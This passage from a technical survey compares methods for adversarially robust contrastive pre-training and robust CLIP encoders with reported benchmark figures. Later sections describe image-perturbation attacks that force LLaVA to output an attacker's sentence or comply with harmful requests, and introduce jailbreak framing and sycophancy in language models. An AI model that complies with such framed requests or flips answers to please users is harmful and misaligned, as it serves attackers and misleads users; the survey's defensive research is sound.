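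Jiang and colleagues developed adversarial contrastive learning (ACL) at about the same time. Its final version gives the attacked views a contrastive loss of their own:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(v_1,v_2)+\max_{\|\delta_1\|,\|\delta_2\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(v_1+\delta_1,\,v_2+\delta_2)\Big]$$

Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are two views of an image, and $\ell$ is SimCLR's contrastive loss, with the other images in the batch as negatives. The algorithm repeats these steps:

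1. Take a batch of 512 unlabelled images and make two random views of each.
2. Run five steps of PGD on both views together to raise the contrastive loss between them.
3. Compute one contrastive loss for the clean pair and one for the attacked pair.
4. Add the two losses with equal weight and update the encoder.

After 1,000 passes through the data, the user discards the projection head and keeps the encoder. Clean and attacked views use separate batch normalisation layers, for the reason Waseda and colleagues later gave for AR-AT, but share all other weights.

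Jiang and colleagues compared this dual-stream version with two simpler ones, one that matches two attacked views with each other and one that matches an attacked view with a clean view. They then fine-tuned each encoder on labelled data for 25 epochs, using adversarial training with the TRADES loss. The table gives the resulting accuracy in per cent.

| Pre-training | Pairs matched | Clean | PGD |
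|---|---|---|---|
| None (random initial weights) | none | 79.90 | 49.36 |
| SimCLR | clean–clean | 81.57 | 49.97 |
| ACL, adversarial-to-adversarial | attacked–attacked | 78.68 | 50.12 |
| ACL, adversarial-to-standard | attacked–clean | 80.82 | 52.11 |
| ACL, dual stream | clean–clean and attacked–attacked | 82.19 | 52.82 |

Pre-training that matched only attacked views gave lower clean accuracy than no pre-training. Jiang and colleagues argue that enforcing agreement only in the worst case degrades the features. The dual-stream version keeps the ordinary SimCLR loss, so the encoder still has to learn features that work on clean images.

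That second stream depends on the separate normalisation layers. With a single shared set, the dual-stream encoder reached 73.15% clean accuracy and 40.10% accuracy under PGD. The PGD figure is about nine points lower than that of a network with no pre-training.

PGD accuracy improved more on CIFAR-100, from 23.07% to 28.33%, and less on the larger WideResNet-34-10, from 55.46% to 56.72%.

### What AutoAttack left of the gain

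All the ACL figures so far are PGD scores. Two later groups fine-tuned ACL encoders in full and tested them with AutoAttack. They got similar scores for ACL but different gains over supervised training. Zhang and colleagues measured 49.3% for ACL and 46.2% for a supervised network, a gain of 3.1 points. Luo and colleagues measured 49.5% for ACL, only half a point above the 49.0% they got from a carefully tuned, adversarially trained supervised network given the same final fine-tuning. Clean accuracy was about two points higher with ACL in both comparisons.

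ACL made a much larger difference when labels were scarce. Jiang and colleagues first pre-trained an encoder on all the images. They then fine-tuned a copy of it on the few labelled images and used that copy to guess labels for the rest. Finally, they trained the original pre-trained encoder adversarially on all the images with the guessed labels. With labels for 1% of the images, this method reached 50.67% PGD accuracy and 75.66% clean accuracy, compared with 30.46% and 41.88% for UAT++, an earlier semi-supervised method without pre-training.

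Luo and colleagues later measured 45.65% under AutoAttack for ACL with 1% of labels. No matching figure exists for UAT++, whose developers did not release the code or the trained network.

Most of this gain probably comes from more accurate guessed labels. With ACL, 86.7% of the training images were labelled correctly, compared with only 37.7% without pre-training. Selfie, another pre-training method, gave 46.8% correct labels and 37.8% robust accuracy, so robustness rose with label quality. Ordinary SimCLR pre-training might also have produced accurate labels, but Jiang and colleagues did not include it in this comparison.

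### DynACL and the strength of augmentations

Freezing the encoder shows more directly how robust the pre-trained representation is. Luo and colleagues trained a linear classifier on clean images on top of ACL's frozen encoder and measured 37.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, nearly nine points below supervised adversarial training. They attribute much of this gap to the augmentations.

Contrastive learning needs strong augmentations. A tight crop of one cat's fur may look much like a tight crop of another's, so matching each crop to its own image indirectly draws the representations of the two cats together. Mild augmentations create less of this overlap, so images of the same class cluster less clearly.

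One problem with using strong augmentations in adversarial training is that the encoder learns to withstand attacks on heavily altered images, while the test images are unaltered. The gap between training and test images, by a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, was about six times as large with contrastive augmentations as with the mild crops and flips of supervised adversarial training.

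Second, strong augmentations can make views from different classes almost identical. A classifier can be robust on two training images of different classes only if some colour value differs between them by more than 16/255, because the attacker may change each value in either image by up to 8/255. CIFAR-10 images meet this condition under mild augmentations, but under strong ones the smallest distance between classes is close to zero, partly because a crop of a completely black or white region looks the same whatever the rest of the picture shows.

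A fixed medium strength raised ACL's robust accuracy to only 41.8%. DynACL instead starts strong and weakens the augmentations as training proceeds:

$$s(t)=1-\Big\lfloor\frac{t}{K}\Big\rfloor\frac{K}{T}$$

Here $s$ is the strength, $t$ is the current pass through the data, $T$ is the total number of passes and $K$ is 50. When $T$ is 1,000, the strength falls by 0.05 every 50 passes. At full strength a crop may keep as little as 10% of the picture, and at half strength it keeps at least 55%. DynACL also shifts weight from the clean contrastive loss to the adversarial one. Both weights start at 1, and in the last 50 passes the clean weight is about 0.37 and the adversarial weight is about 1.63.

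With a frozen encoder, DynACL raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 37.6% to 45.0% but lowered clean accuracy from 79.3% to 77.4%. Luo and colleagues then added a short second stage, called DynACL++, which groups the images into clusters, treats each cluster as a class, and trains the encoder adversarially on those classes for 25 passes. This raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 46.5% and clean accuracy to 79.8%. Supervised adversarial training was about equally robust, at 46.2%, but had higher clean accuracy, at 84.4%.

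DynACL++ still trailed supervised training on CIFAR-100, at 20.1% compared with 23.3%. On STL-10, which has few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, it was far ahead, at 47.2% compared with 29.2%.

The schedule seems to make encoders more robust to attack but somewhat less robust to ordinary image corruptions. In *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested frozen encoders on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. At the mildest level, DynACL's accuracy was 73.9%, compared with 76.6% for ACL, but the two were almost equal at the most severe level. Xu and colleagues suspect that the weak augmentations late in training make the encoder fit clean CIFAR-10 images too closely. After full fine-tuning, DynACL was slightly better than ACL on corrupted images.

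### DeACL and the two-stage approach

DeACL separates the two goals that ACL pursues at once. In the first stage, Zhang and colleagues train an ordinary SimCLR encoder with no attacks. In the second, they freeze it as a teacher and train a second encoder, the student, to reproduce its representations while withstanding attacks. The student's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=D\big(f(x),\,z\big)+2\,D\big(f(x'),\,f(x)\big)$$

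where $f$ is the student, $z$ is the teacher's representation of the image $x$, $x'$ is an attacked copy, and $D$ is cosine distance. The first term teaches the student what the teacher has learned about clean images. The second penalises any movement of the representation under attack. The attack itself pushes the student's representation away from $z$, so $z$ does the job that a label does in supervised adversarial training.

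With a frozen encoder, DeACL reached 45.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and 80.2% clean accuracy, compared with 39.1% and 77.9% for ACL in the same tests. Its second stage does not need negatives, because the targets differ from image to image, which prevents collapse. Adding a contrastive term to that stage lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.3% to 34.2%.

The separation also lets each stage have its own settings. Strong augmentations in the second stage reduced accuracy under AutoAttack to 6.9%, which agrees with Luo and colleagues' diagnosis, though the drop is far larger than theirs. Weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small, also mattered, because adversarial training needs much more of it than the very small amount used in SimCLR-style training. With as little weight decay as ACL uses, DeACL scored only 34.8%, below ACL. Part of ACL's weakness may therefore come from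 its settings rather than from combining the two objectives.

The choice of teacher had a moderate effect. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 45.3% with SimCLR and 46.3% with MoCo v2, both contrastive teachers, and between 41.3% and 44.1% with three teachers trained without negatives.

### A penalty from a causal graph

Xu and colleagues start from a causal graph, a diagram of which quantities influence which. They assume that an image has two independent causes, its content and its style, and that only the content determines the label. A random augmentation is then an intervention that changes the style. Adversarial pre-training adds a path to the graph, from the image through its attacked copy to the prediction. If the representation depends only on content, the prediction along this path should be the same for every augmentation.

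Their method, adversarial invariant regularisation, turns this requirement into a penalty. For an image $x$ and an augmentation $u$, let $v_u$ be the view, $v_u'$ its attacked copy, and $s$ the cosine similarity between two representations. The program computes

$$q_u(x)=\frac{e^{s(x,\,v_u')/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s(x_k,\,v_{u,k}')/\tau}}\cdot\frac{e^{s(v_u',\,v_u)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s(v_{u,k}',\,v_{u,k})/\tau}}$$

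where $\tau$ is the temperature and $k$ runs over the images in the batch. The first factor grows when the attacked view stays close to the original image, and the second grows when it stays close to the clean view. The penalty compares two augmentations of the same batch:

$$\sum_x q_1(x)\log\frac{q_1(x)}{q_2(x)}$$

This example uses only the first factor, with two images and a temperature of 0.5. The first image has a similarity of 0.8 to its attacked view under one augmentation and 0.4 under the other, while the second image has 0.6 under both. The first image's share of the total is therefore 0.60 under the first augmentation and 0.40 under the second, which gives a penalty of about 0.08.

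If the attack instead lowered every similarity to −0.5 under both augmentations, all the shares would be equal and the penalty would be zero. The penalty therefore rewards only consistency between augmentations, and resistance to the attack has to come from the adversarial contrastive loss. Xu and colleagues add this penalty and a version of it without attacks to that loss, each with a weight of 0.5.

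The gains fit this reading. With a frozen encoder, the penalties raised DynACL's clean accuracy from 75.4% to 78.1% but its accuracy under AutoAttack only from 45.05% to 45.17%. Its accuracy on mildly corrupted images rose from 73.9% to 76.6%, which recovered what DynACL had lost relative to ACL. ACL gained 1.8 points in clean accuracy and 1.5 points under AutoAttack. DynACL's gains under AutoAttack were larger on CIFAR-100 and STL-10, at about 1.1 and 1.2 points. Xu and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning three times but used a single pre-trained encoder for each baseline, so their small error margins don't include variation between pre-training runs.

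The table compares these methods under AutoAttack, in per cent, with the encoder frozen and after full adversarial fine-tuning.

| Pre-training | Measured by | Frozen: clean | Frozen: AutoAttack | Fine-tuned: clean | Fine-tuned: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | Luo and colleagues | 84.4 | 46.2 | 80.2 | 49.0 |
| RoCL | Luo and colleagues | 77.9 | 26.1 | 78.5 | 45.0 |
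| ACL | Luo and colleagues | 79.3 | 37.6 | 82.1 | 49.5 |
| DynACL | Luo and colleagues | 77.4 | 45.0 | 81.8 | 50.5 |
| DynACL++ | Luo and colleagues | 79.8 | 46.5 | 81.9 | 50.3 |
| DeACL | Zhang and colleagues | 80.2 | 45.3 | 84.0 | 50.4 |
| DynACL with the causal penalty | Xu and colleagues | 78.1 | 45.2 | 82.1 | 50.6 |

The improved methods are between seven and nine points more robust than ACL with frozen encoders, but only about one point more robust after full fine-tuning. Someone who has labels for the whole dataset and can run adversarial fine-tuning therefore gains little robustness from choosing a newer method, although DeACL's clean accuracy is about two points higher.

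### Contrastive loss or adversarial examples?

These methods combine a contrastive loss with adversarial examples, and either could be responsible for the robustness. Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, compared contrastive learning without labels, supervised contrastive learning and ordinary supervised learning, each with and without adversarial training. They examined the networks' layers using centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two layers represent the same images.

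Under all three schemes, clean and attacked images produced clearly different representations after ordinary training but very similar ones after adversarial training. Ghofrani and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes representations converge towards a universal set of features, whichever loss the network started with.

This evidence is indirect because the scores compare layers within one network. Two networks can each represent clean and attacked images similarly and still rely on different features. Ghofrani and colleagues also report that greater similarity near the end of the network is associated with greater robustness, but Waseda and colleagues found that the invariance penalty that produced the highest similarity did not produce the most robust network.

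ACL's own comparison more directly separates the effect of the contrastive loss from that of the attacks. SimCLR pre-training, which uses the contrastive loss without attacks, supplied 1.7 of the 2.3 points that ACL added to clean accuracy after fine-tuning, but only 0.6 of the 3.5 points that ACL added under PGD. The difference is larger with frozen encoders, where SimCLR alone has almost no robustness at this budget. DeACL also suggests that the robustness comes mainly from the attacks, because its robust stage works better without a contrastive term.

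The adversarial examples therefore provide most of the robustness, and the contrastive loss mainly replaces the missing labels. The contrastive loss still helps when labels are added later. In Ghofrani and colleagues' tests with 20-step PGD, the most robust networks had adversarial contrastive pre-training followed by full adversarial fine-tuning. The same fine-tuning hardly changed the networks whose pre-training had already used labels. A likely reason is that fine-tuning gave the contrastive encoder information about classes that the other networks already had.

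### The cost of training

Adversarial contrastive learning is slow because contrastive learning takes many passes through the data, and the adversarial version also computes an attack for every batch. In ACL, each of the five attack steps processes two views per image and the update then processes four, for a total of 14. SimCLR processes two, so ACL takes roughly seven times as much computation per batch.

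DeACL learns without labels first and trains against attacks afterwards, so the two increases in training time add instead of multiplying. If learning without labels takes ten times as many passes as supervised training, and attacks make each pass take seven times as long, doing both at once takes 70 times as long as supervised training, while doing them one after the other takes 17 times as long. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.45 GPU-days for DeACL, 2.65 for ACL and 3.18 for RoCL.

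The other improvements save little time. On a single RTX 3090 graphics card, ACL took 32.7 hours, DynACL 29.4 and DynACL++ 30.3. AdvCL, a 2021 method that adds a third view and pseudo-labels from an encoder pre-trained on ImageNet, took 105 hours. With its own encoder frozen, AdvCL reached 42.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, but only 37.5% when Luo and colleagues took the pseudo-labels from an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 instead. Its advantage over ACL comes from the extra data rather than the longer training.

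Pre-training makes adversarial fine-tuning faster. An ACL encoder reached 47.4% accuracy under PGD after one pass of adversarial fine-tuning, while a network with random initial weights needed 74 more passes to match it. However, the pre-training itself took 1,000 passes, far more than the 74 it avoided. It therefore makes most sense when labels are scarce or when several tasks will share the encoder, provided that later fine-tuning does not remove the encoder's robustness.

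The computation required has also kept most of this research on small images. Xu and colleagues knew of no earlier results for ACL or DynACL at high resolution, so they pre-trained on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, at 256 by 256 pixels. They had to cut the batch size from 512 to 256 for a ResNet-18 and to 128 for a ResNet-50 because GPU memory was limited. DynACL reached 57.2% accuracy under AutoAttack with the ResNet-18 and 59.0% with the ResNet-50. Adding their penalty raised each figure by just over one percentage point.

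## Keeping robustness when a pre-trained encoder is reused

Someone who reuses a robust encoder can freeze it and train a linear probe, fine-tune all its weights on clean images, or fine-tune them on adversarial examples. These options differ in how much compute they need and how much of the encoder's robustness they preserve.

A linear probe leaves the encoder unchanged, so an attack can move the representation no further than before. The new classifier may still be fragile, because the direction of the movement also matters. Suppose an attack can move the representation by 0.1 along one axis and 0.5 along another, and two classes of the new task lie 0.4 apart on both. A boundary halfway between the classes is 0.2 from each, so a classifier that uses only the first axis withstands the attack and one that uses only the second does not. Both classifiers are equally accurate on clean images,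 so training on clean images does not favour the first. Adversarial linear fine-tuning does favour it, because it trains the linear layer on attacked images.

Ordinary fine-tuning changes the encoder, and its training loss has no term that limits how far an attack moves the representation. *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) leaves ordinary fine-tuning out of its experiments on the grounds that it cannot preserve robustness. The paper attributes much of the robustness lost in reuse to a mismatch between the encoder's pre-training task, matching views of one image under attack, and the new classifier's task of separating classes.

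### AdvCL

Fan and colleagues designed AdvCL so that a pre-trained encoder stays robust under a linear probe trained only on clean images. It uses four views of each image. Two are ordinary random views, and the third is an attacked copy of the uncropped image. The fourth keeps only fine detail, such as edges and texture, because attacks tend to alter it. AdvCL makes this view by computing the image's Fourier transform, removing the low frequencies and transforming the rest back.

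Most of the benefit comes from attacking the uncropped image during pre-training. A linear probe reached 43.5% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 when pre-training attacked the cropped views, as in ACL. Attacking the whole image raised this to 50.2%, and adding the fine-detail view raised it by another 0.3 points. Luo and colleagues similarly found that attacks on heavily augmented images prepare an encoder poorly for unaltered ones.

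AdvCL also gives the encoder some information about classes. A separate encoder, pre-trained on ImageNet without labels, computes features for the training images, and a clustering algorithm uses them to sort the images five times, into 2, 10, 50, 100 and 500 groups. AdvCL treats each group as a class and adds an adversarial classification loss for these pseudo-labels. The full method reached 50.5% PGD accuracy and 80.9% clean accuracy, compared with 48.9% and 77.7% without the pseudo-labels.

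The table gives Fan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results in per cent, for a ResNet-18 with a budget of 8/255.

| Pre-training | Linear probe: clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Adversarial fine-tuning: clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 79.8 | 44.4 | 42.2 | 79.9 | 49.9 | 46.2 |
| RoCL | 79.9 | 39.5 | 28.4 | 81.0 | 51.4 | 47.9 |
| ACL | 77.9 | 42.9 | 39.1 | 82.2 | 52.8 | 49.3 |
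| AdvCL | 80.9 | 50.5 | 42.6 | 83.6 | 52.8 | 49.8 |

With a linear probe, AdvCL leads supervised adversarial training by six points under PGD but by less than half a point under AutoAttack. It therefore roughly matches a supervised encoder without using CIFAR-10 labels.

Adversarial fine-tuning of the whole network raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 4 points for the supervised encoder, 7 for AdvCL, 10 for ACL and nearly 20 for RoCL. The supervised encoder gained least, as it did in Ghofrani and colleagues' tests, which fits the task-mismatch explanation. Adversarial linear fine-tuning gave smaller gains of 1.6 to 3.6 points under PGD.

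Robustness falls further when an encoder is reused on a different dataset. Fan and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 encoders on STL-10, where linear probes reached 22.3% accuracy under AutoAttack with the supervised encoder, 25.3% with ACL and 25.7% with AdvCL. The supervised encoder had been more robust than ACL on CIFAR-10, so robustness on the first task did not predict which encoder would transfer better. Adversarial fine-tuning raised the three figures to 33.1%, 32.5% and 34.7%. With encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-100, however, ACL's linear probe was about a percentage point more robust on STL-10 than AdvCL's.

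### A bound for tasks not yet known

Nguyen, Lim and Torr (2022), in *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning*, prove a bound on the loss an attacker can cause in a later task. Their encoder turns an image $x$ into a normal distribution $p(z|x)$ of possible representations, and the classifier works from random draws. For any labelling of the same kind of images,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\;\le\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}+\frac{M}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x')\big)\Big]}$$

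where $x'$ ranges over the permitted attacks on $x$, and $M$ is the largest loss the classifier can have on a single draw. The second term needs no labels, so pre-training can reduce it before anyone has chosen a task. TRADES penalises a similar divergence, but between class predictions, which do not exist until there is a task.

The bound is simpler when the distributions all have the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction and the worst attack moves the mean by a distance $d$. The divergence is then $d^2/2\sigma^2$ and the second term is $Md/2\sigma$. Both depend on the ratio $d/\sigma$, so the encoder cannot lower the penalty by shrinking $d$ and $\sigma$ by the same factor.

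Because the loss can never exceed $M$, the bound is useless once $d$ reaches $2\sigma$. A guarantee about accuracy needs a much smaller $d$. When the classifier is wrong, the correct class has a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least $\ln 2\approx0.69$. With $M=5$, a clean loss of 0.3 and $d=0.1\sigma$, the bound is 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, so attacks can succeed on at most 0.55/0.69, or 79%, of images. If $d$ doubles, the bound rises to 0.8, which is above 0.69 and so guarantees nothing about accuracy.

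Lowering $M$ helps less than it seems to, because it also raises the lowest clean loss a classifier can reach. Nguyen and colleagues cap the loss at $M$ by giving every class a minimum probability of $e^{-M}$, and suggest $M=3$ as an example. With ten classes, that minimum is about 0.05, so the highest possible probability is 0.55 and even a perfect classifier has a clean loss of about 0.6. With 1,000 classes, $M$ must be at least 6.9, because the minimum probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

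The bound is also uninformative for an ordinary encoder without noise, because any change in the representation then makes the divergence infinite. It holds only if the new task's images come from the distribution on which the divergence was measured. As with adversarial training, a maximum estimated with PGD gives no guarantee. Fine-tuning the encoder changes the divergence, so the user would have to measure it again.

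A penalty that is too strong can also merge classes. Nguyen and colleagues consider two images from different classes that are less than twice the perturbation budget apart. The penalty pulls both representations towards that of the image halfway between them, so the classifier may no longer tell the two apart. Luo and colleagues also found this conflict under strong augmentations.

### TeCoA and FARE

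Preserving existing uses matters most for encoders that many systems share, such as CLIP. Its developers trained an image encoder and a text encoder contrastively on 400 million pairs of images and captions. To classify a photograph, a program encodes a phrase such as "A photo of a cat" for each class and picks the class whose phrase has the highest cosine similarity to the image. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training examples of the classes. It has almost no resistance to adversarial attacks. In the tests below, attacks with a budget of 2/255 reduced CLIP's accuracy to zero.

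Ordinary adversarial training would damage the match between images and texts, according to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a review of defences. Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, therefore kept the text encoder in the training loss. Their method, TeCoA, attacks each training image and fine-tunes the image encoder to match it to the text of its class:

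$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TeCoA}}=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;-\log\frac{e^{s_y(x+\delta)}}{\sum_k e^{s_k(x+\delta)}}$$

Here $s_k$ is the similarity between the image and the text for class $k$ (with any temperature included), and $y$ is the correct class. The texts for the other classes act as negatives. TeCoA raised average robust accuracy by over 31 points on ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, identify two weaknesses. The loss uses only the ImageNet class texts, so training can distort an image's similarity to any other text. It also depends only on angles, so training can change the length of a representation freely, and larger systems built on CLIP use the length too. Their alternative, FARE, uses neither labels nor texts:

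$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big\|f(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\big\|^2$$

$f_0$ is the frozen original encoder and $f$ is the new one. Since $\delta$ may be zero, the maximum is at least as large as the movement of the clean representation, so one term limits the movement of both clean and perturbed representations. Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that an image's cosine similarity to any text changes by at most twice the distance its representation moves, divided by the length of the original representation. If that length is 10 and the representation moves by 1, no similarity can change by more than 0.2.

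They fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder, a large vision transformer, on ImageNet with both methods. They then attacked the encoders with the first two components of AutoAttack. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the training budget after each method's name.

| Encoder | ImageNet clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 13 other datasets, clean | Others, 2/255 | Others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
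| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2 | 62.3 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2 | 46.1 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2 | 60.6 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4 | 52.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

TeCoA is clearly better on ImageNet, whose labels it uses. On the other datasets, FARE's main advantage is that its clean accuracy is seven points higher. The difference is largest for fine distinctions. On car models, accuracy fell from 77.9% to 37.9% with TeCoA at 4/255 but only to 63.8% with FARE. Neither method preserved accuracy on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, where it fell from 62.6% to below 27% with all four robust encoders.

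FARE's half-point lead in the last column comes almost entirely from PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images. At 4/255, FARE scored 50.2% on PCAM and TeCoA scored 44.0%. Both had a clean accuracy of 50.0%, which is no better than guessing, and a classifier that always gives the same answer would score about 50% under any attack. Without PCAM, FARE averages 31.0% and TeCoA averages 30.9%.

### The encoder inside a vision-language model

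LLaVA connects CLIP's image encoder to a language model, which can then describe images and answer questions about them. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the encoder in LLaVA-1.5 with versions trained by FARE and TeCoA at a perturbation budget of 2/255, without retraining anything else. They averaged the scores on two captioning datasets and two question-answering datasets, though the two kinds of score use different scales. Without an attack, the average was 76.2 with the original encoder, 71.1 with FARE and 61.6 with TeCoA. Under attack at the same budget, it fell to 2.3, 33.2 and 28.3, respectively.

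They also tried to make LLaVA produce an exact sentence of the attacker's choice, such as advice to sell shares. They used six target texts with 25 images each and ran the attack for 10,000 steps, because it was much less successful with 500. The attack succeeded every time with the original encoder, even at 2/255. With encoders trained at 4/255, it never succeeded at either budget.

Robust encoders only partly stopped images designed to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. With the original encoder, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 requests without an attack and 36 under the strongest attack, which had a perturbation size of 64/255. With FARE, it complied with 13 and 23. A robust encoder can limit how many more harmful requests the language model accepts when an image is altered, but it doesn't make the model refuse requests it would accept without an attack. Schlarmann and colleagues warn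 that better attacks may lower the apparent protection.

Another drawback is that LLaVA more often reported objects that were not in the picture. Its score on POPE, a test of this error where higher is better, fell from 84.5 to 80.8 with FARE and to 75.9 with TeCoA at 2/255.

### Successors to FARE and TeCoA

FARE's clean accuracy falls sharply at large training budgets, and its training can be unstable early on. *LORE* (Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues, 2025) adds a limit on the squared distance a clean representation may move, set as a share $\rho$ of its original squared length. A small network raises the penalty for images that exceed the limit. In experiments, LORE had higher robust accuracy than a fixed penalty at comparable clean accuracy. The limit keeps every similarity to a text within $2\sqrt\rho$ of its original value, but at $\rho=0.1$, one of the paper's settings, that allows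 a change of up to 0.63. This guarantee is weak, so the case for LORE rests on its measured results.

Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026) introduce TRAG, which has the strongest results in a broad comparison, in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*. They point out that FARE penalises movement equally in every direction, although some directions matter more for matching images to texts. By contrast, methods that match predictions protect only the directions that separate the listed class names.

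TRAG uses the frozen text encoder to estimate which directions matter. It calculates how the text representation of each of the 1,000 ImageNet class names would move if the encoded words changed slightly. For each image, it gives most weight to the names that fit the picture best, and penalises movement of the image representation most along the directions in which the representations of those names would move strongly. TRAG adds this penalty to TeCoA's loss, so training uses ImageNet labels.

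At 2/255, Cui and colleagues compared TRAG with older methods, including QT-AFT, which trains with detailed image captions, and AGFT, which uses the original model's softened predictions as targets. The first four columns give average accuracy (%) over ImageNet and 15 other datasets. The last two give LLaVA's captioning score on the COCO dataset with the ViT-L/14 encoder.

| Method | ViT-B/32 clean | ViT-B/32 robust | ViT-L/14 clean | ViT-L/14 robust | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked |
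|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 49.2 | 26.3 | 64.1 | 40.0 | 101.9 | 40.4 |
| FARE | 57.1 | 29.3 | 69.1 | 45.0 | 115.7 | 70.1 |
| QT-AFT | 56.1 | 29.9 | 69.1 | 45.4 | 117.9 | 71.3 |
| AGFT | 56.4 | 33.6 | 67.4 | 46.8 | 102.9 | 38.4 |
| TRAG | 59.6 | 35.1 | 70.8 | 49.5 | 116.2 | 73.5 |

AGFT was the second most robust classifier but did no better than TeCoA inside LLaVA. Zero-shot accuracy therefore does not show whether an encoder still works in a larger system.

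Part of TRAG's lead over FARE comes from the labels. With ImageNet excluded, its advantage in clean accuracy on ViT-B/32 shrinks from 2.5 to 1.7 points, though its advantage in robust accuracy stays at about five. FARE still had higher clean accuracy on flowers, food, cars and aircraft. When Cui and colleagues replaced TRAG's penalty with one that treats all directions equally and kept the rest of its training, clean accuracy was 58.7% and robust accuracy was 34.4%. The choice of directions therefore accounts for less than one point of each, and most of the gain in robustness over FARE comes from the rest of the training.

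The comparison probably also understates TeCoA. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), which introduced QT-AFT, notes that TeCoA does better with stronger training attacks and a different optimiser than its developers used. Cui and colleagues ran each method with its own configuration, and TeCoA's robust accuracy on ImageNet was 23.3%, slightly below FARE's 23.8%. Schlarmann and colleagues had used the improved settings and a larger encoder, and found TeCoA 16 points ahead of FARE on the same dataset.

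Two other methods from 2026 have less evidence supporting them. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports average gains over FARE of 2.5 points in clean accuracy and 6.4 in robust accuracy at a budget of 1/255. TRAG's gains over FARE at that budget were 1.8 and 5.7 points on a slightly different set of datasets, so the two methods may be about equally good. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) trains on attacked images and captions from the web instead of ImageNet classes. When Cui and colleagues trained all the methods on the same three million web pairs, this method averaged 29.0% robust accuracy, compared with 30.1% for FARE and 35.1% for TRAG.

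With far more computation, a developer can include attacks in pre-training. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained an encoder called ΔCLIP from scratch on about a billion web images, attacking the images so that they matched the wrong captions. Under attacks of size 4/255, ΔCLIP kept 60.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 42.5% for TeCoA and 35.4% for FARE. Its clean accuracy was 74.8%, close to the original CLIP's. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions, its robust accuracy was 81.5%, about twice that of either TeCoA or FARE.

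ΔCLIP also uses a larger network, larger input images, more data and extra machine-written captions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial pre-training. Wang, Xie and colleagues say that adversarial training often adds 5 to 10 times the computation of CLIP training, which is already computationally heavy. FARE's two passes through ImageNet take about 0.2% of the computation used for CLIP's original training. ΔCLIP also has its own representation space, so a system built on the original CLIP would need retraining to use it.

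### Choosing how to reuse an encoder

1. If existing systems depend on the encoder's representations and cannot be retrained, use FARE, which needs only unlabelled images. A training budget of 2/255 preserves more clean accuracy, and 4/255 protects better against stronger attacks. LORE is worth trying if clean accuracy falls too far.

2. If the encoder is an image-text model and labelled images are available, compare TRAG with FARE. Training took about four hours for TRAG and three for FARE on two RTX 3090 graphics cards with the ViT-B/32 encoder. Test both inside the systems that will use them, since a good zero-shot classifier can still make a poor encoder for LLaVA.

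3. If only one task matters and it has plenty of labels, fine-tune the whole network adversarially. For CLIP with a fixed list of classes, a well-tuned TeCoA is a reasonable choice because there are no other uses to protect.

4. If labels or computation are scarce, freeze an encoder that is already robust and train a linear probe. Training the probe on attacked images may add a few points, but each attack has to run through the whole encoder. Avoid ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights unless a new test shows that the robustness has survived.

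5. Consider adversarial pre-training from scratch only with web-scale data, a very large computing budget and the freedom to retrain every system that will use the encoder.

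## Training language models to respond consistently

In image training, a model learns to ignore rotations, colour shifts or small pixel changes. A language model instead has to ignore text added to a prompt when that text should not alter the answer. Most of this work concerns two kinds of added text. The first is a stated opinion, such as "I think the answer is B". A model's tendency to switch to B because the user said so is called sycophancy. The second is a misleading frame around a harmful request, such as a role-play. The frame is called a jailbreak if the model refuses the plain request but complies with the framed one.

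Text has no obvious equivalent to a limit of 8/255 on how much each pixel can change. Researchers therefore usually train on a collection of example additions to the prompt, as with random augmentation, instead of searching for the worst one. Deciding what the model should ignore is also harder for text than for images. A small tilt never changes what a photograph shows, but a user's opinion is sometimes right, so the model shouldn't always ignore it.

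### Matching answers or matching activations

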